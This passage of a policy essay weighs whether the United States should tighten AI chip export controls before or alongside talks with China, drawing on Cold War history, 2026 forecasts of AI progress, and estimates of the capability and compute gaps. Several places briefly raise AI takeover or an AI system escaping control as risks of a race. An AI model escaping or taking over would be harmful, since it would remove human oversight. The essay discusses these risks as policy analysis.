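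Stalin may also have refused because of the terms. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory to inspection and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to build more. A government could reject those terms even if it had no hope of catching up. American support for the plan may not have been deep either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for control can attract broad but tenuous and sometimes cynical support. The plan's failure therefore can't show how a rival would respond to a leader that offered more.

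Dean Acheson had chaired the committee behind the first draft of the American plan. As secretary of state from 1949, he came to believe that Moscow would respect agreements only where the West was strong enough to enforce them. In early 1950 he called for the West to create "situations of strength" before negotiating seriously. American defence spending more than tripled by 1953, partly because of the Korean War.

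In *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, described how the West kept postponing negotiations under this policy because there was always another weapon to build or another ally to arm first. Meanwhile, the Soviets were building weapons too. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* estimates that the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five. By 1953 the American arsenal was several times larger, but its advantage had fallen from sixty to one to about ten to one.

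Winston Churchill had foreseen this in October 1948, when, as leader of the opposition, he argued that the Western countries should present their demands while they alone had the atomic bomb. His plan also put pressure first, but it called for talks immediately, whereas Acheson's policy set no date for them. When Stalin proposed a reunited, neutral Germany in March 1952, the Western governments asked for free elections first and went ahead with plans to arm West Germany. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin's offer was sincere. The Western governments didn't test it, partly because talks would have interrupted the military build-up that was supposed to make talks possible.

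Events in 1955 support Acheson's view better. The Soviets agreed to withdraw from Austria in return for its neutrality, just as West Germany was joining NATO. But Stalin had died two years earlier, and his successors wanted calmer relations for reasons of their own.

Moscow accepted limits only later, when it was less far behind. By the time it signed the SALT agreements in 1972, it had more land-based missiles than the United States. American pressure may have helped, because Moscow wanted to stop American missile defence, where it feared falling behind, but it was bargaining as a near-equal. McGuire himself says that nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the two sides reached two agreements within nine months. On that account, a shared fright led to agreements after a long American lead had failed to.

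None of these cases is very close to AI. A few bombs were enough to deter an attack, so the Soviets could hope to get most of the benefit without matching the American arsenal. If a lead in AI keeps bringing further advantages, a lagging China might feel more helpless than the Soviet Union ever did. Premise 1 plausibly describes why rivals refuse to agree, but the Cold War gives much less reason to hope that they will agree once they are far enough behind.

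### Whether there is time to wait

Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous have moved a long way in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes regular forecasts. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's middle estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

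Then METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent. They all now think that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

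Other forecasters are slightly more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent (*Quickly, There's No Time*, November 2026). He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a much later estimate, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper notes that estimates have fallen quickly since.

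We can compare these dates with the time that pressure needs. A lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month, however fast the leader moves. To go from eight months to eighteen, the United States would need China to make no progress for ten months. If the controls instead cut China's pace in half, so that each month it made the progress that took American developers two weeks, the lead would take twenty months to reach eighteen months and thirty-two to reach twenty-four. Counting from December 2026, that would be August 2028 and August 2029. The controls would also take time to slow China, because it would keep using the chips it already has.

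If the November forecast is right, both dates fall after AI has taken over much of AI research. The United States would then be starting serious talks during the period they were meant to make safe. China might become discouraged sooner. McGuire's approach depends on Beijing seeing a wide and rapidly expanding gap, and Beijing could see that gap coming before it reached its full size. But the Soviet record gives little reason to count on that.

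The sooner AI is expected to become dangerous, the stronger the case for denying China chips now and the weaker the case for putting off talks. Amodei said in 2025 that the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. If so, a chip sold this year will be running in a Chinese data centre during that period, and a ban is worth having even if China can get round it by 2035. But if AI becomes dangerous in 2027, putting pressure first will leave no time for talks. Pressure first therefore suits a middle length of time, long enough for the lead to grow and a deal to follow but too short for China to build a chip industry that makes the controls pointless.

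Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they think China could probably steal the method for training one, and perhaps the weights. Such a theft could eliminate the lead over China almost immediately.

The forecast could easily change again. It moved sharply in under three months, largely because of one report, and the forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events coming after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do. Waiting until the lead is secure before offering anything is a bad plan for the first reason.

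### Telling the rival how to end a restriction

If the leader imposes a restriction without making a demand, the rival learns only that the leader wants it to be weaker, and its obvious response is to become less dependent on the leader. If the leader says instead, "We will stop selling these chips in six months unless you let inspectors into your largest data centres", the rival knows what would prevent the ban and, later, what would end it. The rival may still refuse, but it can do so without concluding that the leader means to keep it weak forever, and its officials who favour a deal have specific terms to argue for. Western governments tied their sanctions on Russia to its invasion of Ukraine in this way.

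The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a further reason to begin with a threat. His article *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) points out that a government willing to give way has every reason to do so when it is threatened, before sanctions do it any harm. The sanctions that are imposed therefore mostly target governments that had already decided to resist, and anyone who judges economic pressure only by those cases will underestimate how often it works. In the cases Drezner examined, the threat alone was often enough to win concessions.

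His book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) is less encouraging for a dispute with China. Drezner argues that governments are quickest to sanction their adversaries and get the least from them. An adversary expects more disputes and worries that conceding now will weaken it in those, while an ally can concede without that worry. This is a problem for pressure first as well, since an adversary resists imposed sanctions for the same reason. Both works suggest keeping demands small. A threat is more likely to get China to accept a reporting line for AI accidents than a cap on its training runs.

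The student essay in China Focus reaches a similar view using three conditions for this kind of leverage set out by William Norris, who studies economic statecraft. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of them. That claim is too broad for advanced chips, which China plainly struggles to replace. The third condition is the persuasive one, since no amount of economic pain is likely to make a state abandon an interest it considers vital.

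The same essay argues for negotiating AI rules early. About two dozen organisations in the two countries do the most advanced work, and both governments can call in their chief executives. In five years there may be many more such organisations, along with powerful models that anyone can download and run, and rules will be harder to enforce. The case for applying pressure first assumes that waiting improves the terms because the leader gets stronger, but by this argument they get worse as the technology spreads.

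In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) suggests an even smaller first step, in which officials exchange information about risks and how to test for them, without expecting an agreement. Later, a neutral body could set standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and auditors would test every model against them, including open Chinese ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, fears that each country will ban the other's best models, which would hurt American companies too. He names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models, and cites an estimate that such models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. His proposal mostly involves contact between the two countries, and the United States could try it without loosening any chip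 rules.

The main objection to threatening export controls first is that it gives the rival time to stock up. In 2023 the Dutch government announced limits on exports of certain chipmaking machines before they took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. ASML attributed much of the rise to old orders that it could fill because customers elsewhere had delayed theirs. Even so, a buyer who expects a ban has good reason to take delivery early, and a machine can make chips for many years.

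The leading state can reduce stockpiling by holding monthly sales to last year's average until the deadline, or by giving weeks of notice instead of a year. Stockpiled chips also fall behind newer ones within a few years. Chipmaking machines are a greater risk because a factory can keep using them to make new designs. Rented computing is the safest target for a threatened cutoff because nobody can store it. A government could therefore impose controls on machines without warning and still use threats for rented computing.

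A threat must also be believable. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said publicly that the present chip restrictions are sufficient, and Nvidia would lobby hard against new ones, so China could reasonably let a deadline pass to see what happened. The United States has restricted advanced chips since 2022, so putting talks first would now mean holding back new restrictions while saying exactly what would end some of the old ones. If it relaxed the rules and hoped that talks would follow, it would give up its leverage without asking for anything.

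### Restricting and talking in the same period

Some agreements don't depend on who is ahead. Neither government wants the other to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack, whether the lead is eight months or twenty-four, so it makes little sense to postpone a warning hotline until China feels beaten. Even people who expect little from talks accept this. Amodei guessed that treaties and shared goals might make things 10 per cent safer, and thought that "we should absolutely seize that 10%". Mowshowitz supports the export controls but thinks that an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely (*On The Adolescence of Technology*).

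Doing both at once also protects a government that doesn't know which premises are true, because neither pressure first nor talks first does well on both short and long timelines. If AI becomes dangerous in 2027, the government at least has officials who know their Chinese counterparts and a working channel for reaching them. If the danger doesn't come until 2035, the controls will have been slowing China in the meantime.

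How well this works depends on whether the government links the talks to the controls. If it keeps them separate, progress on accident warnings doesn't have to wait for a trade deal, and China can't get chips by promising to answer a hotline. But China may refuse to talk on those terms. It used the 2024 meeting to complain about the controls, and McGuire believes it sees safety talks as a way to get them lifted. Since then, though, China has agreed to set up a safety channel and to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, while the chip restrictions stayed in place. It seems willing to discuss measures that don't slow its AI development, even without relief from the controls.

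China will want something in return for accepting limits that would slow it down, so the United States would have to link those limits to its export controls. Talks on such a trade could start immediately, with the United States offering to ease the restrictions that are easiest to restore. For example, it might license Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of computing if they let an outside auditor check what they train, and stop the service if the auditor loses access. It could keep its ban on selling China the best chips the whole time. This arrangement would give China a reason to accept checks now, and the United States would lose little if the deal collapsed.

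Linkage may lead a government to hold back safety measures it would have taken anyway, so that it can trade them for concessions. Linkage also requires officials who can coordinate trade, security and technology policy from week to week. Washington now restricts rented computing while it licenses H200 chips, so a Chinese negotiator might fairly ask which of the two reflects its real policy.

### The case against provoking a race

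Rendall and colleagues question the belief, shared by the other arguments, that the United States and China are racing and that somebody must win. They see three dangers in acting on this belief. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, since each side would automate more of its military, find it harder to judge the other's strength and fear falling permanently behind. And the winner might build something that no one can control. Powerful AI is quicker to build without making it safe, so the least careful developer has an advantage in a race. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

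They think Aschenbrenner's plan skips the hardest part. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm it with bearable losses. The plan also assumes that an American government with that much power would want a safety agreement and wouldn't use the technology against its own citizens. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, makes a related objection to Amodei's coalition in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that building such a system first is not a victory if nobody knows how to control it.

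Rendall and colleagues' claim about China is more open to dispute. They find that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have created almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither China nor the United States has the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the early nuclear age.

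Anthropic says China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that companies there smuggle hardware and copy American models. This shows that China wants to catch up, but not whether it wants to reach superintelligence first, since a company might do the same things just to sell a better product. Secrecy would be better evidence of that goal, and MacCarthy reported in July 2026 that China was moving to keep its most capable models closed and restrict them to approved users. Shortly before that, the United States had begun deciding who could use American models. Each government may be responding to the other, which is how Rendall and colleagues expect a race to start.

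They advise putting safety first, both alone and in cooperation. The United States could bring Chinese experts into existing safety forums and publish what it learns about keeping AI under control, since it gains nothing if China loses control of a system. During the Cold War it told the Soviets about permissive action links, locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Amodei, from the other camp, told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

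A government could follow this advice while refusing to sell advanced chips, but not while announcing that it means to dominate or using every month the controls gained to build faster. So Rendall and colleagues' argument is less about whether to restrict chips than about how the leader uses the time. If American companies used their lead to be more cautious, as Amodei hopes, China would have less to fear from being behind, but if they used it to get further ahead, Beijing would see the controls as part of an attempt to win outright.

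### What would count against each order

Each order depends on guesses about how the rival will behave, and governments can watch for signs that a guess was wrong.

| Order | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | The rival loses hope of catching up, and then gets a fair offer, before AI becomes too dangerous | The rival still expects to catch up after the leader has closed the main loopholes, or AI takes over most AI research while the leader has offered nothing |
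| Talks first | The rival believes the threat, prefers the deal and can't stock up in the meantime | It buys several years' supply before the deadline, or ignores the deadline because it expects the leader's own companies to block the restriction |
| Both at once, linked | The two sides can exchange small steps that each can check and reverse | The rival holds back safety measures it would have taken anyway, or collects its share and then shuts out the auditors |
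| Both at once, kept apart | Safety talks are worth having for the rival even without relief from the controls | It cuts off the talks or the warning line each time a new control appears |
| Restraint to avoid a race | The rival isn't yet racing and will answer caution with caution | It gathers its best chips and researchers in a secret state project although the leader has held back |

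## Estimating how long the lead and its bargaining value will last

A government that puts pressure first is betting that it can get better terms later than it could get today. Whether the bet succeeds depends partly on its lead, which can mean a lead in model capability or in compute. The capability lead is measured by how many months one country's best models trail the other's, and the compute lead as a ratio, such as ten to one. The bargaining value of a restriction is different from both, because it depends on how well the rival can manage without a deal.

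The capability lead, the compute lead and the bargaining value of American chips can change separately. If Chinese developers get better at copying American models, the capability lead shrinks while the compute lead stays the same. If Huawei one day makes enough chips for Beijing's top priorities, an offer of American chips will be worth much less to China, even if American companies still have ten times as many.

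### How far behind Chinese models are

The lead is usually estimated by counting the months between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that scored as well on tests. McGuire's figure of eight months agrees with test results that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in May 2026. The center considered DeepSeek V4 Pro the best Chinese model so far and rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

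The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, on which Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at about six and a half months, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*).

Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models,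 estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

In the most recent measurement, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, scored models released between May 2024 and December 2026 on one fixed set of tests, because the popular indexes keep changing theirs. Open models were mostly two to six months behind on the day they came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out only 64 days after an American model first reached its score. By 3 December that gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Release-day figures therefore show the gap at its smallest, before it grows again until the next release.

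The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions or on others like them. In cybersecurity, which worries governments most, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

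Benchmark scores can mislead without the dates when models reached them. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on one benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a different index and the best American model scored 65. Many months of progress may add only a point or two on a test that the top models have nearly mastered, while a new set of harder questions can immediately open a wide gap.

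A fair estimate of the lead in general ability in late 2026 is four to eight months, but this covers only publicly released models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so a comparison of public models would have missed it. The lead may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are finding it harder to rent chips and to copy American models.

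The larger figures that supporters of a pressure-first approach rely on are projections. McGuire projects a lead of 18 to 24 months, and Anthropic projects 12 to 24 months by 2028. Both assume that Washington closes the main loopholes, and neither includes a model for estimating how many months of lead tighter controls would produce. Most of the 12-to-24-month range exceeds the widest gap that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

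### How much compute each country has

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The Institute for Progress estimates about 16 to 1 for the compute that developers use to train models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch counts chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents doesn't count as Chinese.

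Analysts also disagree about how many AI chips China makes and how much computing power it has. Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If the United States had the equivalent of 28 million, that range alone would put the ratio of US to Chinese computing power between about 6 to 1 and 16 to 1.

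Yearly production is more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's below 4 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar answer in December 2025 by multiplying the chip speeds in the two companies' published plans by assumed production. Even when McGuire doubled the high public estimates of Huawei's production, its total computing power came to only 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

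The main obstacle for now is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

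Smuggled and rented American chips cover part of China's shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress forecast that at the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The institute made the forecast before Washington restricted rented computing in November. If the United States stopped both rentals and smuggling completely, a 10 to 1 American lead in compute would become about 16 to 1.

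Raising the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's would not lengthen the capability lead by the same proportion. McGuire notes that the compute behind the largest training runs has multiplied by 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about 23 months to reach the leader's present level, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

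Part of the explanation is that discoveries spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers talk to each other, change jobs and rebuild other companies' breakthroughs from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. American companies also have far more customers than their rivals do, and use much of their compute to serve them.

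Copying may account for much of the rest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress calculation that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about thirteen months, and that copying through distillation removes roughly half of it. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how long the lead would be without copying. But if the calculation is roughly right, stopping distillation could add as much to the American lead as a large cut in China's chip supply.

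### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

A restriction loses its bargaining value once the rival can replace what it can't buy. Critics say the controls bring this closer by forcing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and market figures seem to support them. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI compute market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Taipei research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers to have 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 per cent in 2025 (The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026)). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026)), and has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters,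 to early 2027.

Investors reacted to the restrictions on rented computing as the critics would predict. The day after Washington announced them, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 per cent at their lowest, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9 per cent.

Software developers seem to have responded as well. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers on GitHub copied language-model projects to work on. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for China-associated projects and by 0.012 for US-associated ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The study shows an association, and Chinese developers had other reasons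 to adopt open models in those years. Efficient methods save money everywhere, so some of the shift would probably have happened without the controls.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, sees little evidence that China's efforts will threaten the American lead in chips. It notes that Beijing started its main chip industry programmes years before the controls. The Institute for Progress adds that, whatever Washington did, Beijing would probably use government purchasing rules to keep up demand for Chinese chips, so American sales would add to China's compute without replacing domestic production. Beijing's conduct this year fits that view. It resisted Nvidia's H200 when Trump offered the chip, then let a few companies buy limited quantities.

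Some of the fall in foreign market share is therefore Beijing's own choice. Market share also measures where China's chips come from, not how many it has. If all imports stopped tomorrow, Chinese suppliers would have the whole market, but China would have less compute.

The evidence on chip quality favours supporters of the controls. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation. Because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that twofold advantage until 2030.

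Chinese laboratories mostly complain of a shortage of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Companies that want to buy those chips have a reason to say so, but DeepSeek's failed training run is harder to discount. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories also lack capital.

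Both readings can be partly right. Controls on chips give Huawei customers, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them and how good those chips are. Together, the controls have probably made China try harder to make chips while keeping its output low. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how they force Chinese companies to choose between building the best model they can now and preparing for a future under sanctions.

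The critics' best evidence may turn out to be in software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI developers push them to their limits and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's tools, now that the controls are forcing them to do more of their work on Huawei chips. China would keep those improvements even if Washington later dropped the controls. The process is at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

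Selling China more chips to slow this down would add a lot to its compute right away. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make annually on its own until 2028 or 2029. Washington has already approved nearly 900,000 chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide roughly as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026, if Beijing let companies take them all.

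### What a restriction is worth in a negotiation

Bargaining theory starts from what each side would get if the talks failed. A side that would do well without a deal can hold out for more. In the simplest version, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a deal on AI is worth 100 in total. Without one, the leader gets 40 and the rival 30, so the deal adds 30. They split that equally, and the leader ends up with 55 and the rival with 45. Now suppose the leader tightens its controls for a year, after which it would get 50 without a deal and the rival only 10.

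| | Leader without a deal | Rival without a deal | What a deal adds | Leader's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| After a year of tighter controls | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| After the rival replaces the chips | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |

The leader should wait a year for a deal worth 70, rather than take one worth 55 now, only if the chance of losing everything during that year is below about 21 per cent (15 divided by 70). The leader could lose everything if, for example, an AI system escapes control or the rival attacks before it falls further behind. If the chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 56 on average (80 per cent of 70), barely more than the 55 available today.

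If the rival's own chips restore the old values before the two sides sign, the leader gets 55 again and has taken the risk without gaining anything. With a 20 per cent risk, waiting stops being worthwhile if the rival's no-deal value rises from 10 to just 12.5, because the leader's share then falls to 68.75, and 80 per cent of that is 55.

The leader's share depends on the difference between the two sides' no-deal values, so a restriction that lowers both equally does not increase that share. If a chip ban lowered China's no-deal value by 10 and also lowered the United States' by 10 through lost sales and scarce minerals, the split would stay at 55 and 45.

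The example also shows why the leader might threaten tighter controls before imposing them. Suppose both sides can foresee what a year of tighter controls would bring, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. Waiting is then worth 56 to the leader and 24 to the rival, or 80 in total. A deal today is worth 100, so there are 20 to share. An equal split gives the leader 66, which is 10 more than it can expect from waiting. To get the extra 10, the leader has to convince the rival that it would tighten the controls if there were no deal.

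Real governments don't know these numbers, may not split the gain equally and can misjudge each other's position. Talks depend on how well each side thinks the other could manage without a deal. Export controls hardly came up during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Chan told the South China Morning Post that the biggest change since 2022 was Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. If Beijing believes it can do without American chips, Washington can't get much for them, even if Beijing is wrong.

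Two months later, China's foreign ministry sharply protested the restrictions on rented computing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. McGuire had already argued that China's refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. China seems willing to accept the controls it has planned for but strongly opposed to losing access it still uses. If so, access to rented computing would be worth more in talks than a licence for an older chip that Beijing is already discouraging companies from buying.

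How long the lead keeps its bargaining value depends on whether China wants to match the United States or just to have enough chips for its own needs. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's memory industry grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, so China would remain far behind in a race for the most powerful models. But it is more than the 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress expected China to have from all sources at the end of 2027. A government that mainly wanted AI for its factories, hospitals and army might by then see little reason to accept inspectors in return for chips.

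The compute lead could therefore outlast the bargaining value of the chips by years. On present evidence, American chips should still be valuable to China through 2028. After that, their value will depend increasingly on Chinese memory production, which few outsiders can measure well.

### What to watch

Chinese chip factories give the earliest warning that the lead is shrinking. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei cut the two in its newest chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because SMIC couldn't make enough good large ones. If Huawei starts shipping chips with large processors in quantity, the yield, or share of chips that work, has probably improved. SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory manufacturer CXMT to go from 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT gets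 there a year early and most of the memory works, American chips will lose their value sooner.

Access to rented compute can change much faster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of all their compute, and a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models. In April ChinaTalk had put the share of all compute at more than a third, so these figures are rough. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented compute that Washington cuts off delays China's supply of advanced compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Cutting off half would delay compute by five or six months, and capability probably by less. Officials know where to look first, because three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese customers.

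Release dates can help show which restriction is working. According to Chan, a crackdown on copying affects Chinese developers sooner, because they use American models' answers mainly to refine models they have already built. A loss of rented compute affects the long first stage of training that a new flagship model needs. Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. If small updates slow while flagships arrive on time, the crackdown on copying is probably having more effect than the chip rules.

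Copying and theft can also close the gap without any change in chip supply. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted copying by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design. Outsiders can look for signs of copying by checking whether a Chinese model does much better on the tasks American models are known for than on unfamiliar private tests, though training on public test questions would produce a similar pattern. Even if China stole a model's weights, the compute lead would matter, because China would need a great many chips to run the model for millions of users or to develop it further.

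A government cannot tell from any of these signs when its lead is big enough to make an offer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about losing to China will always produce another reason to wait. A government that intends to negotiate later can guard against this by deciding now what will trigger an offer. It might choose to make one when the gap on private tests reaches twelve months, when CXMT's memory output passes a set level, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

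## Competing at home while seeking restraint abroad

While a government waits for a better moment to negotiate, its companies can extend their lead by training the next model as soon as the last one works, or they can use some of that lead to work on safety. A company seven months ahead of its nearest rival can hold back a finished model for two months of testing and still release it five months ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete fiercely partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead this way.

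President Trump opposes calls to slow down and says that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules in order to win rests on three false assumptions: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving faster makes the country safer.

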